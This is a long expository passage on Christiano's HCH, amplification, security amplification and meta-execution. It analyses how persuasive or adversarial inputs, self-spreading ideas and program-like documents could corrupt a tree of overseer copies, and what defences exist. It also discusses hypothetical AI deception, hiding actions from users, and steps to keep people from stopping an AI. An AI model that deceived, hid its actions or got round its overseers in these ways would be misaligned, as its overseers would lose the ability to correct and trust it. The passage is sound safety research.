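nodes, each of them a copy of Hugh working on one question. To produce a training example for the eleventh model, Hugh only has to consult the tenth model three times, and the resulting model answers in one step.

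The result can't be more capable than the learning method behind it. Christiano also expected a conflict between capability and safety. A more guarded Hugh refuses more questions and trusts fewer answers, so the system achieves less but is more likely to reflect his interests. Christiano didn't know whether a prudent person could have both capability and safety.

### Random failures and shared failures

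Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If each of the 88,573 nodes in the ten-level tree has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing like this, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^88,573, or about 8.5%.

Voting almost removes this risk. Suppose three copies of Hugh receive each question, read the same sub-answers, and report whatever at least two of them agree on. A node then fails only if at least two of its three copies fail, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. This triples the work, but the chance of any node failing across the whole tree is only about one in 3.8 million. Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification. In practice, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

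Suppose instead that one question in a million contains an argument that would persuade any copy of Hugh to sabotage the work. All three copies read it and vote for sabotage.

| Kind of failure | One copy per node | Majority of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails at random, one time in a million | 8.5% of runs | 1 run in 3.8 million |
| One question in a million persuades every copy | 8.5% of runs | 8.5% of runs |

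Voting can even make the argument more likely to succeed. An argument that persuades 60% of the copies that read it will persuade a majority of three copies about 65% of the time.

Simulated copies may also share failures that would be random among real people. Colleagues differ in how they slept and what is on their minds, but copies of Hugh that start from the same recorded state and receive the same question will think exactly the same thoughts, unless the designers add some randomness. If Hugh was recorded on his one bad day in a million, every node will start from that day's state of mind.

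### Up the tree and down again

The 8.5% is the chance that something fails somewhere. A bad answer only affects the final one if every copy between it and the root relies on it. Let *s* be the chance that a copy who receives a bad answer produces a bad answer in turn. A failure *d* levels down reaches the root with probability *s*ᵈ, and there are 3ᵈ nodes at that level. With a failure rate of one in a million per node, the expected number of failures that reach the root, in a million runs, is

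1 + 3*s* + (3*s*)² + … + (3*s*)¹⁰.

If Hugh never notices a bad answer, this figure is 88,573. It falls to 171 if he catches half of them and to about 2.5 if he catches four in five. When *s*, the share of bad answers he misses, is below 1/3, a deeper tree is hardly riskier than a shallow one, but above 1/3 each new level adds more risk than the last.

Hugh may well catch most honest mistakes, for example because a false lemma doesn't fit with the other two. He is less likely to catch an answer that contains the argument that corrupted its author, since the same argument will probably work on him. He may also miss an argument whose individual steps all look sound.

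Corruption can travel downwards too. A copy might find a harmful passage in its question and quote it in a sub-question without understanding it. A copy already persuaded by a harmful argument could pass it on deliberately. A node directly below the root could use a third of the tree (29,524 nodes, including itself) to make its answer more convincing. If that answer persuades the root, the root may repeat the argument to any branch it has not yet consulted.

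One writer on HCH argued that a reader who picks library books at random may come across one that converts him, but that this is much more likely if somebody who wants to convert him recommends the books. The writer thought that a carefully chosen Hugh, working in a serious frame of mind, would resist most political ideology, but worried more about threats. Suppose a copy of Hugh uses an automatic theorem prover to look for unwelcome consequences of his theory, and it returns a valid proof that many simulated copies of him will suffer forever unless he follows its instructions. Nobody has ever met a convincing argument of this kind, but a powerful search examines arguments that people have never considered.

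The writer thought it much harder to make a convincing case in 280 characters than in a book, but he didn't rule out that such a short message could convert somebody. A critic answered that the message only needs to get the copy who reads it to ask the next question, not make the whole case, because the next answer can continue the persuasion. The writer also found it plausible that many short strings, perhaps including some that look like nonsense, would change a person's goals, although they would be hard to find.

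One proposed defence is a rulebook that forbids copies from running unrestricted searches and lets them decline political and decision-theoretic questions. Wei Dai objected that the tree could not then help with moral and social progress, and that rivals might pose such questions anyway. A hostile AI outside the tree could also look for a message that seems innocent but leads some copy to write a harmful question. The rulebook's writer admitted that it was not meant for such opponents. Another defence has extra copies read everyone's notes and remove any branch that looks corrupt, which roughly doubles the work. But those copies read the same arguments as the ones they are checking, so the arguments could corrupt them too.

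### Ideas that survive because they spread

A harmful idea can arise without anyone designing it. Christiano noted that a group puts selection pressure on the patterns of thought that circulate in it, and that some of these patterns might come to pursue goals of their own.

Suppose that a copy of Hugh with one habit of thought passes it on in an average of 1.2 of its three sub-questions, and a copy with another habit passes that one on in an average of 0.8. Ten levels further down, an average of about 6.2 copies have the first habit and about 0.1 have the second. An idea's truth affects how far it spreads only if it makes Hugh more likely to repeat the idea.

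A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* described an extreme case, in which the machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. This machine satisfies the definition of HCH, because it answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano agreed that the definition allows several solutions if the chain of questions need not end. He said that excluding the bad ones would take work, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own. Building the tree up from an unaided Hugh removes this ambiguity, but a brainwashing answer could still arise at some level and spread from there.

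Another commenter doubted that the lasting patterns would look like brainwashing. A pattern of flashing lights that compels the viewer to reproduce it stops working after a few copying errors. A pattern lasts only if a person who receives a slightly weakened version restores it. The commenter expected such patterns to resemble exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. One might be an eagerness to agree with whoever is asking. No single message would then look like an attack, and a reviewer who was also a copy of Hugh might find nothing odd in any of them.

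A group can also go wrong while every member behaves well. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the tree maximise a fixed and possibly mistaken goal, which approval-direction was supposed to avoid. Christiano thought that selection among ideas could probably be handled by making both individuals and groups more reliable and harder to attack, though he found the subject confusing and lacked tools for analysing it. He worried more about accidental goal-seeking, because good sense would not be enough to prevent it. The people in the tree would need a theory of which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and no such theory exists yet.

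### What distillation could make permanent

In the tree, corruption ends with the run because the next question starts with fresh copies of Hugh, but distillation can preserve it. Suppose that in the fifth round an assistant's argument leads Hugh to a false conclusion, and that similar questions keep producing the same argument. Engineers train the next model on Hugh's answers, so it learns to give the false conclusion directly. In the sixth round Hugh sees the conclusion without the argument. To find the step where he went wrong, someone would have to go back to the records of the fifth round.

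Random failures in the training data do less harm than shared ones. If one training answer in a million is bad and the answers to similar questions are good, the model will most likely learn the pattern in the good ones. When many answers share a failure, that failure is part of the pattern, and a more accurate model reproduces it more faithfully.

If distillation copies every bad answer and Hugh never notices any, the share of bad answers roughly triples in each round, since each answer depends on three others. If that share starts at one in a million and new failures arise at the same rate in each round, it reaches 8.5% after ten rounds of amplification, the same as in the tree. But the model will tend to fail on the same questions repeatedly, while the tree's failures vary each time someone consults it.

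The living Hugh takes part in every round, so he has a chance to correct what the assistants have learned. By the same arithmetic as before, bad answers stay rare if he catches more than two-thirds of them. That is plausible for mistakes he can recognise, but much less plausible for a conclusion he has come to believe himself.

### Doubts about the person at every node

These calculations assume that Hugh reasons well until something corrupts him. Wei Dai doubts that people reason well enough to begin with. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both boxes. Dai counts this as evidence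 against human reasoning, though many philosophers would defend the choice. He also says that almost everyone is overconfident about almost every subject, including ethics. He asked Christiano how future historians might explain why HCH had been a good model for AI to approximate when people seem to reason so unreliably.

If Dai is right, every copy of Hugh shares these errors from the start, and no vote would reveal them. Christiano answered that his case for safety no longer depended on HCH being good, but on whether a team of weaker agents can defend itself against a stronger one. A researcher working on OpenAI's alignment plans understood this as the question of whether a capable AI could slip malicious code past a motivated supervisor who has an equally capable AI to help. In another exchange with Dai, Christiano said that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to keep people in control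 while they reflect however they prefer, but that it doesn't need to share the values they would reach.

This requires much less of the tree, which has to recognise a dangerous plan but can leave living people to work out what is good. In the meantime, though, an approval-directed agent acts on the tree's verdict, and a stronger opponent would look for exactly the kind of error that every copy shares. Dai thought laboratories should have much stronger theoretical foundations before relying on such a scheme, but that in practice sceptics had to prove it unsafe.

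Another critic objected that HCH is an agent, even when people describe it as a tool for answering questions. Suppose Hugh knows that writing "42" will save the world and that writing anything else will doom it. If somebody asks him for the capital of France, he will write "42", and so will a faithful HCH, which fails at the task because it shares his values. HCH will also deceive people whenever Hugh would do so in its position, and Hugh has never been in that position. Somebody who would not ordinarily manipulate anyone might feel differently with a trillion dollars, or with the equivalent of centuries of thought and no time left to persuade people honestly.

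A defender replied that the first such system could be a meek research assistant that works on whatever question it receives. The critic argued that this contradicts the reason for trusting the system, which is that it imitates Hugh. A meek system would have to stop imitating him whenever he would prioritize something else over the question. Rules about what he may write don't help much either, because they don't change his motives and he may look for a way around them.

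When a critic raised a similar worry, Christiano said he mostly didn't consider it a major issue. In a real project, he argued, "Hugh" would be a workflow with contractors, supervisors and long discussions of cases where they disagree. During training, these people would answer the kinds of question that matter, so they would notice and mark down any outputs that tried to bribe or threaten them. They would also make few value judgements, because their job would be to help build a process that responds properly to evidence. Christiano accepted that their errors could be systematic and even worse than random, but he thought this was far from a system turning against its users. He didn't think the motives of the people involved were "a large part of the story".

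The critic answered that anyone who writes free text makes a value judgement with every sentence. If workers privately believe another answer would do more good but stick to the question to keep their jobs, they are hiding their aims, and a model trained on their answers might learn to do the same.

Christiano saw the main danger in outputs that machine learning has optimised so heavily that they make their readers behave badly. He thought any human would struggle to withstand such outputs, whatever their motives, and that the outputs would probably be causing havoc in the outside world too.

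## Security amplification: making harmful inputs harder to find

Some arguments might persuade every copy of Hugh, the overseer. As a defence, Christiano proposed building a group of copies that is harder to fool than any of its members. He described the problem on 26 October 2016 and called it *security amplification*. The task is to use a policy A (any rule for responding to inputs, such as a trained model of Hugh) to build a new policy, A⁺, for which a harmful input is many times harder to find. An input is harmful if it makes the policy fail to do even roughly what people want, whether through trickery, a threat or a bug in the screen that Hugh reads.

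A responds in about a second, while A⁺ may take a day, so A⁺ can consult A tens of thousands of times. Engineers then distil A⁺ into a fast model, which becomes the A of the next round. Each round has to remove some of the weaknesses that the first model inherited from Hugh, but it doesn't have to make the model more capable.

Each round has to multiply the difficulty of finding a harmful input. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to find an input that fools the first model. After 20 rounds, the attacker needs about 120 years if each round doubles the time, but only 21 hours if each round adds an hour.

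Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find a harmful input rather than by the share of inputs that are harmful. If finding one is hard enough, nobody will come across one in practice, and neither will a search for high ratings. A group with modest abilities could then safely grade the results of an enormous search, which he saw as one of the main benefits. The method needs a starting policy that is already fairly secure, as he thought a careful person would be, because copies of a policy that often fails on random inputs can't build anything trustworthy.

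He also noted that security amplification removes only inherited vulnerabilities, that every distillation can add learned ones, and that the model may be unable to represent a fully secure policy. He added that the method can't protect Hugh from the model he is training, because each distillation already depends on Hugh being able to oversee that model properly.

### Reliability amplification

Six days earlier, Christiano had written about failures that happen at random. He imagined drawing a policy from a distribution in which a small share ε of policies are hostile and the rest are benign. Reliability amplification has to turn this into a distribution with a much smaller hostile share.

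Majority voting achieves this when a question has one right answer. For questions where three good copies might give three different answers, Christiano proposed a discussion. Three copies talk, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the program chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

The probability that at least two of the three copies are hostile is about 3ε², which is tiny. The probability that exactly one is hostile is about 3ε. If the other two can't tell its proposal from their own, its proposal wins a third of the time, so the discussion leaves the overall risk at about ε. If they can cut its chance of winning to one in 30, the risk falls to a tenth of ε.

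Good copies must therefore be able to recognise good proposals. Christiano gave the example of a policy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree at all, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%. The copies must also have similar abilities, because a far more intelligent hostile copy could dominate a discussion with two ordinary people. In a task with several steps, they need a shared plan as well as a vote on each action. Otherwise they may choose an opening move that only one copy knows how to follow up, and the others can't take over if that copy fails.

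Discussion leaves each copy less time to think about the task, so it lowers the group's capability. Combining copies to increase capability does the opposite, because it creates more places where something can go wrong. Suppose one round of capability amplification gains Δ′ in capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one round of reliability amplification loses Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating them improves both if

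Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 100, one round of reliability amplification makes up for the failures added by two rounds of capability amplification. The system makes progress as long as those two rounds add more capability than the round of reliability amplification removes. Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain.

A discussion, like a simple vote, doesn't fix weaknesses that all the copies share, and trained models share weaknesses too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a text. The groups did better than single models, but systems trained to score highly with them could still exploit their errors, because all the models in a group made similar ones.

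### Meta-execution

For inputs that would corrupt any copy, Christiano proposed *meta-execution*, in which many copies answer a question without any of them reading all of it. Each copy works with short messages containing pointers, which are labels for other messages that the copy can open or pass on unopened. The research organisation Ought explains the method in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* using workers who each have 15 minutes. A worker couldn't read a list of a million items in that time, but could leave it unopened and ask a colleague to "sort the list #1".

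Suppose Arthur, the approval-directed agent, needs a rating for a plan described in a long document. Meta-execution would work roughly like this:

1. The program stores the document as a tree of messages. The top one might read "the text that starts with sentence #2 and continues with sentences #3".
2. A copy of Hugh receives the question "What should we do in situation #1?", where #1 contains the document and the request for a rating. He sees the pointer but not what it stands for.
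3. He can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by giving his own reply.
4. He asks a new copy, "Is #1 a request for a rating?" That copy opens as little of #1 as it needs and delegates the rest.
5. The replies may also contain pointers, so he can combine them without reading everything they refer to.
6. The program converts the final reply into an output by asking very simple questions about it, which eventually come down to yes or no.

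In Christiano's version, the whole computation has a fixed budget, such as a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks a question must also give the recipient part of its budget. A copy that runs out has to reply at once, even if only to explain that it needs more. To change a message or a copy, the program saves a new version and leaves the old one unaltered, so nobody has to guess who else might depend on it.

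In an ordinary tree of consultations, Hugh reads a question and decides how to divide it. In meta-execution, that decision becomes a separate problem, which another group of copies solves through pointers. Ought describes this as replacing the worker with a group of workers.

The attacker controls the document, but only the copies who open small pieces of it read it directly. The others read messages from other copies, who try not to mislead their readers. To corrupt a copy in the middle of the process, the attacker has to overcome those efforts. Christiano was most uncertain whether meta-execution could work at all without losing Hugh's good intentions. Even if it did, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security.

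### Three imagined attacks

Christiano tested the idea on three weaknesses that Hugh might have. In one, Hugh fails completely whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group can't learn to avoid the phrase, because it has to become more secure without discovering its weaknesses. The attacker may be more intelligent than anyone in the group, and the copies may not have time to find the weakness themselves.

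Under meta-execution, different copies each read one word of a three-word sentence. Other copies assemble a description of its meaning, such as "the claim that #1 has property #2", where #2 points to "does not have property #3" and #3 points to "is currently doing #4". The copies can then work with the sentence's meaning even though none of them has seen the three words together.

The phrase might still come up when a copy writes a message itself. Christiano therefore wanted copies to vary their wording at random. Suppose an attacker can force a particular idea to come up, and a copy has ten equally natural ways to express it, one of which contains the phrase. The attack then works in one run in ten. If the program takes the majority result of three independent runs, the attack works about 2.8% of the time. Reliability amplification can therefore reduce the remaining risk once the failures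 are random.

None of this would help if Hugh failed on an ordinary phrase such as "one more". In that case Christiano thought it fair to give up, because the starting policy wasn't secure enough. He also considered a harder version in which merely thinking of the phrase makes Hugh fail. Revealing the sentence letter by letter wouldn't protect Hugh, since he might guess the ending after "not playing so". Putting separate words behind pointers gives him less to guess from.

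Reading every document word by word would be extremely slow, but the work can be divided among rounds. In one round, copies split a document into sentences and read each sentence whole. In another, they split sentences into words. The model distilled from one round then does that round's work quickly in the next.

Dividing a text into words doesn't protect Hugh from an argument far more convincing than it deserves to be, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano assumed that hearing other people's arguments usually makes Hugh's beliefs more accurate, and asked what would happen if the arguments came from a much more powerful intelligence.

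The copies could judge it in an abstract form. One copy might ask, "Does #3 follow from #1 and #2?", without opening any of the three, and choose a method for checking whether it does. Other copies would apply the method. Christiano believed people could find procedures of this kind that are more accurate than their immediate impressions, though he regarded this as a question for experiments.

He based his hope on a test for bad persuasion. If Hugh is told that he will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, he should believe X straight away. So if a full description of how he was persuaded would not make him believe X, his evaluation went wrong somewhere. Other copies of Hugh can check an abstract record of his reasoning, which serves as this kind of description.

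If the record still looks convincing, Hugh could be making two possible errors. He may have accepted a bad step, which another round can divide further, or he may be wrong to think that the steps together justify the conclusion. An attacker could exploit the second error with an argument that convinces Hugh at every level, so that he also accepts its abstract record, the record of checking that record, and so on.

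Christiano called this a possible fixed point. If an attacker can find one with a year's work, more rounds will never make an attack take longer than that. He couldn't think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He suspected that an argument that survives so much checking convinces people for reasons they endorse, and he wasn't sure that anyone should call it unreasonable. But reasoning that Hugh endorses at every level may still be bad, because endorsement and legitimacy are distinct. A fixed point could be a mistake in how Hugh judges evidence, which he would repeat each time he checked his own judgement.

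The last weakness is an intuition that nobody can break into smaller steps. Hugh may be able to answer some questions within 20 seconds without knowing how. Most of these answers might be right, but a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make him panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could build an argument whose conclusion depends on that answer.

Christiano suggested asking many copies about random variants of the case and comparing their answers with their reactions to similar cases. Other copies could look for reasons to distrust the intuition without experiencing it. The group could also treat the reaction only as evidence. If thinking about a case convinced Hugh that some action was extraordinarily important, the group would take this seriously but would not have to perform the action. If an intuition passed every such test, Christiano saw no grounds for calling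 it a vulnerability, though he wasn't sure that people should be comfortable with it.

### Measuring the complexity of an attack

In a later essay, Christiano tried to explain why division should make attacks harder. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts a single copy, and *k*⁰ the level below which questions are too simple to divide. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the group can divide any dangerous question until every piece is below *k*ᴬ and therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

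To define complexity, he imagined how he would produce a question at random if he used only strategies that weren't actively evil. He might type random characters or ask about an event in his life. Half the time, he would think of another random question, consider how to answer it, and choose one of the sub-questions that arose. Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that this process produces the question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is

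*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in a million attempts has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Now suppose each question leads to N sub-questions, and that *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a particular sub-question *Q*′. Then

µ(*Q*′) > Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2N.

The process produces *Q*′ if it uses the sub-question strategy, which happens half the time, then generates one of the *Q*ᵢ, and then selects *Q*′ from that question's N sub-questions. The total probability of producing *Q*′ is higher than the probability of this path because the process might also reach *Q*′ by another strategy.

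With 16 sub-questions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. If only one question could lead to the sub-question *Q*′, *Q*′ could be up to 5 bits more complex than that question. *Q*′ is guaranteed to be simpler only if more than 32 equally likely questions could lead to it. Someone who reads only *Q*′ would then be missing at least 5 bits of information about the original question.

For example, "When did #1 happen?" could arise from "Did #1 help cause the Great Depression?", "Was #1 a result of the Spanish flu?" and many other questions. If 1,024 questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, lead to it, their total probability is 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the sub-question has fewer than 35 bits. If only eight such questions led to it, the bound would be 42 bits, and the sub-question might be more complex than the original. A copy who quotes a distinctive passage in full risks this, because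 few other questions would contain that passage.

Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody could find a better one. He thought a full argument would also have to show that questions and their sub-questions form a network in which no small cluster leads mainly back to itself. He had not proved this for any real way of dividing questions.

The argument also requires simple questions to be safe, which people could test directly. Christiano calculated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions.

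He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contained an attack, and he would be surprised to find one that worked on a careful overseer. If someone tested 100 million random questions and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident that attacks made up fewer than three in 100 million such questions. A deliberate search, by contrast, relies on testers knowing what to look for, and they may not recognise the kind of attack that a more capable intelligence would devise.

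Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. He didn't know where in between attacks would appear. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so dividing into 50-bit pieces may or may not be safe.

### A weaker overseer

Hugh can do some things only when he sees a whole problem. Dai's example was translation: a fluent speaker can translate a sentence, but can use the knowledge that makes this possible only by reading sentences. If no copy reads more than a few words, most of that knowledge becomes useless. Christiano admitted that after enough rounds the group might not know French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

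He proposed to go on dividing tasks anyway. This would leave an overseer who can answer only perhaps the billion most common questions. In principle, engineers could record the overseer's answers in an enormous table and look them up as often as they liked. The scheme's ability to solve hard problems depends on whether enough lookups would produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

If they would, the table contains a small core from which all other reasoning can grow. Christiano thought finding such a core was an important research problem. Assuming amplification works well, he gave even odds that it would use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from people.

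Ought points out that a group with pointers and sub-questions can carry out any computation, because each worker could perform one step of a Turing machine while seeing only the current place on its tape. Weak workers can therefore run any program they are given, but this doesn't show that they could work out which program would cure a disease or notice that a proposed program was dangerous.

The group could recover some lost abilities from outside sources. For translation, Christiano suggested dividing a sentence at each possible point, asking what each part could plausibly mean, and then asking which combinations a speaker would likely intend. Copies could also search large collections of text to see how people use a phrase. Dai asked him about a subtly ambiguous sentence that mentioned "some of the undisciplined children" in a class. Christiano sketched how the group would reach one reading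 and said that finding the other would take a much deeper tree.

Dai thought this revealed another difficulty. Distillation requires a model to learn every sub-task, and some sub-tasks may be harder to learn than the original task. Neural networks had learned to translate by training on pairs of sentences, but no network he knew of had learned linguistics and then used it to translate. Similarly, a network might learn to predict a property of molecules directly, while a group that reasoned about the molecules would have to simulate quantum mechanics.

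Christiano replied that the group wouldn't need quantum mechanics. It should find whatever structure lets an ordinary network make the prediction, even if that structure might be a rule that works for no visible reason. He accepted that such a rule would need a separate argument for its safety. Dividing the reasoning into parts offers no protection against a rule that can't be divided.

Dai concluded that the scheme could be safe if it divided tasks finely enough, or as capable as other AI if it didn't, but not both. Christiano answered that he was only trying to match particular training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He thought copying human expertise, as in the translation example, raised its own problems, with or without AI.

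Christiano later added a note to his 2016 essay saying that he still found the general approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason in the note, but his discussion of translation suggests one: dividing tasks destroys abilities that the copies can't rebuild alone, so the group also needs a safe way to learn from the outside world.

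### Whether good intentions survive division

Knowledge of French may be easier to replace than the qualities that make Hugh trustworthy. Christiano wanted the group to be *corrigible*, meaning honest with the user, willing to follow instructions and ready to help correct mistakes. Dai argued that corrigibility also depends on inaccessible knowledge. His essay won the $5,000 top prize in a contest Christiano held for criticisms of his own approach.

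Dai wrote that to help somebody, he forms a picture of that person and uses it to interpret the request. He then balances the request against the person's values while making sure the person stays in control. He couldn't explain how he does most of this. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. A group whose members see only fragments would therefore interpret requests too literally without realising it.

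The group could try to learn these skills from people outside it, but Dai thought it would face the same choice. People asked to judge large pieces of a situation might be corrupted, and the group would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness from them, while small pieces would leave out what the group needs to know.

Christiano distinguished incompetence from disloyalty. Suppose a user asks an AI to make money, and it robs a bank undetected because it doesn't know the user would object. He called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the robbery because it knew the user would have stopped it. He hoped to find a core that never hides its actions for that reason, even if its understanding of people starts out poor and improves as the group grows. He granted that some errors could still be catastrophic, so the group would need enough competence to avoid those.

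Dai acknowledged he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, but pointed out that Christiano's description had suggested the more demanding meaning. Christiano admitted he had no simple definition and called Dai's essay a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification might work.

They continued to disagree about how dangerous the early systems would be. Dai thought an AI that understood its user much less well than a human assistant would either refuse most requests or make more serious mistakes. Christiano answered that understanding the user is one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is. His point is only somewhat reassuring about an approval-directed agent, which may take an irreversible action because the group honestly misread the plan.

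Dai also wondered why the scheme needed people at all. If copies of Hugh follow detailed instructions on tiny inputs, they work like transistors, and programmers could write the same procedure in software. Christiano thought that people could still do considerably more with a small input than hand-written code can. He thought the more important advantage was that distillation could turn a correct but impossibly slow procedure into a fast one. He agreed that distillation would also work for a procedure without people, if anybody could write one.

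### Errors in the division itself

Dai expected meta-execution to introduce new weaknesses even if every copy meant well. Dividing a task into sub-tasks is like programming, and programmers make mistakes. A training process that searches for highly rated actions could exploit a badly designed division as easily as it could exploit a weakness in Hugh.

Christiano suggested keeping the trained model close to an imitation of the overseer, as a quantilizer would, so that it couldn't search very far. But he thought people would have to remove the weaknesses anyway, because a competitive AI must be able to examine many actions and choose the one with the highest rating. Dai thought it safer to let the overseer do these searches. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to examine and avoid generating those likely to fool him, whereas designers have to set the limits of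 a training process in advance.

Correcting a faulty division of a task could also be hard. Suppose the group translates an ambiguous sentence wrongly and the customer complains. The group used two large trees of sub-questions to estimate how likely each meaning was, and nobody saw enough of either tree to know where the error was. A commenter proposed starting from the right answer and working out at each level which sub-answer would have to change, much as gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network. Dai doubted that this would work when several combinations of changes could explain the error.

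Christiano expected to add the failure to a record of past experience and rely on the group to consult it in future, rather than repair trees this way. Dai asked how this would help if the group lacked a concept that linguists hadn't discovered yet. Christiano answered that the aim was to make fewer errors than an ordinary learning system, and that the group would sometimes have to rely on trial and error where such a system does.

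### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Christiano later explained how the copies could word their questions so that the group didn't start maximising a fixed goal by accident. Once the group has a best guess about the user's values, it should ask, "Given that this is our best guess about the user's values, what should we do?" rather than, "Which behaviour is best according to these values?" The answer to the first question can include checking with the user.

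Dai had assumed that the first question already allowed for uncertainty. Christiano replied that, besides allowing for uncertainty, a copy working backwards from the user's values must recognise that a step like "make sure this person can't stop us" is unacceptable. A group that hides its reasoning behind pointers may find it harder to recognise this.

In a debate published by MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a group doesn't inherit the alignment of its members if it understands things they don't. His example was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules. The room may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the meal he wants. Yudkowsky didn't see how a large group of limited agents could produce a powerful understanding without in effect running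 an AI that none of them understood.

Christiano answered that specific kinds of optimisation make a system misaligned, and that he planned to combine the agents without introducing those kinds. He said he was not arguing that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned. His narrower claim is easier to defend, but it depends on the missing theory of which kinds of optimisation to avoid.

Another entry in Christiano's contest won $3,000. It described a way to attack the group without corrupting any of its members. Because the group can carry out any computation, some document might cause it to run the document's contents as a program. Each copy would perform an innocent operation, such as comparing two numbers, while the group as a whole executed the attacker's instructions.

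The entry compared this to *return-oriented programming*, a hacking technique in which the attacker adds no code but makes the computer run short fragments of its existing software in a chosen order. These fragments are often enough to build any program. Limiting what each copy sees might help the attacker, because nobody would see enough to notice what the fragments were doing together.

Every ordinary computer can run any program, so that ability alone is not a vulnerability. The attacker must also find a document that makes the group follow instructions it was only supposed to evaluate. Security amplification requires only that such documents be hard to find, and the critic accepted that they might be. But Christiano's complexity argument doesn't show that they are, because it concerns questions that corrupt one copy, and in this attack no copy is corrupt.

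Ought considered a partial remedy for failures that no worker can see. A worker could ask for a pointer to the record of the entire computation and have other workers examine it, for example to check whether any part had searched through more than a million possibilities. But they would have to examine the record in small pieces, which may be as hard as the group's original problem. Ought thought the group might already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before it could use it to improve.

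In another discussion, a critic argued that many computations probably can't be split into pieces linked by a series of narrow messages without losing something essential. Having each person act as a single logic gate would avoid this, but the computation could then still do anything, even though each person was harmless. The proposal's defender replied that it was probably far from the best version, and that he had meant it to illustrate how safety might survive several handovers between models that weren't badly misaligned to begin with.

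### What became of the proposal

A reader of Christiano's 2016 essay later searched LessWrong and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. Another reader replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved people, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well. Nobody appears to have pursued meta-execution as a defence against harmful inputs in 2025 or 2026. One large AI laboratory's safety plan from April 2025 still combines amplified oversight with training that makes models more robust. It adds monitoring and access restrictions in case the model is misaligned anyway.

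More recent proposals include ideas similar to reliability amplification. In one, a language model generates an answer and several copies of a checker vote on it. If too few approve, the model tries again. Suppose there are five checkers, each of which approves a bad answer one time in ten, and the system requires four approvals. If their errors are independent, a bad answer passes about once in 2,200 attempts.

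*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a method that combines several models. It draws on the outputs that the models are likely to have in common, and it declines to answer more often when their likely outputs overlap less. The method has guarantees about safety and about how often it declines, provided that an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. An input that corrupted most of the models at once would break this condition, so the method, like the vote among checkers, still depends on such inputs being hard to find.

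## What has been proved about safe imitation and decomposed reasoning

A predictor can also use disagreement among its own hypotheses to decide when to stop predicting and ask the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves several guarantees for an *imitator* of this kind, a program that learns to choose the actions that a particular person, the *demonstrator*, would choose. For Arthur, the approval-directed agent, the demonstrator is Hugh, the overseer, and the actions are the ratings Hugh enters.

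Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt. Cohen and his co-authors dropped this assumption, so their results can apply to irreversible decisions.

### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator starts with a list of models of Hugh, each with a prior weight, and adjusts the weights whenever Hugh makes a choice himself. Before each decision, it ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones, meaning those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the first two, since 30 is a third of 90, and drops the last two, since 9 is less than a tenth of 99 and 1 is less than a tenth of 100.

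The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the imitator asks Hugh with the remaining probability. Suppose models X and Y are both plausible, and Hugh can either approve or reject a plan.

| | Approve | Reject | Ask Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
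| Imitator | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

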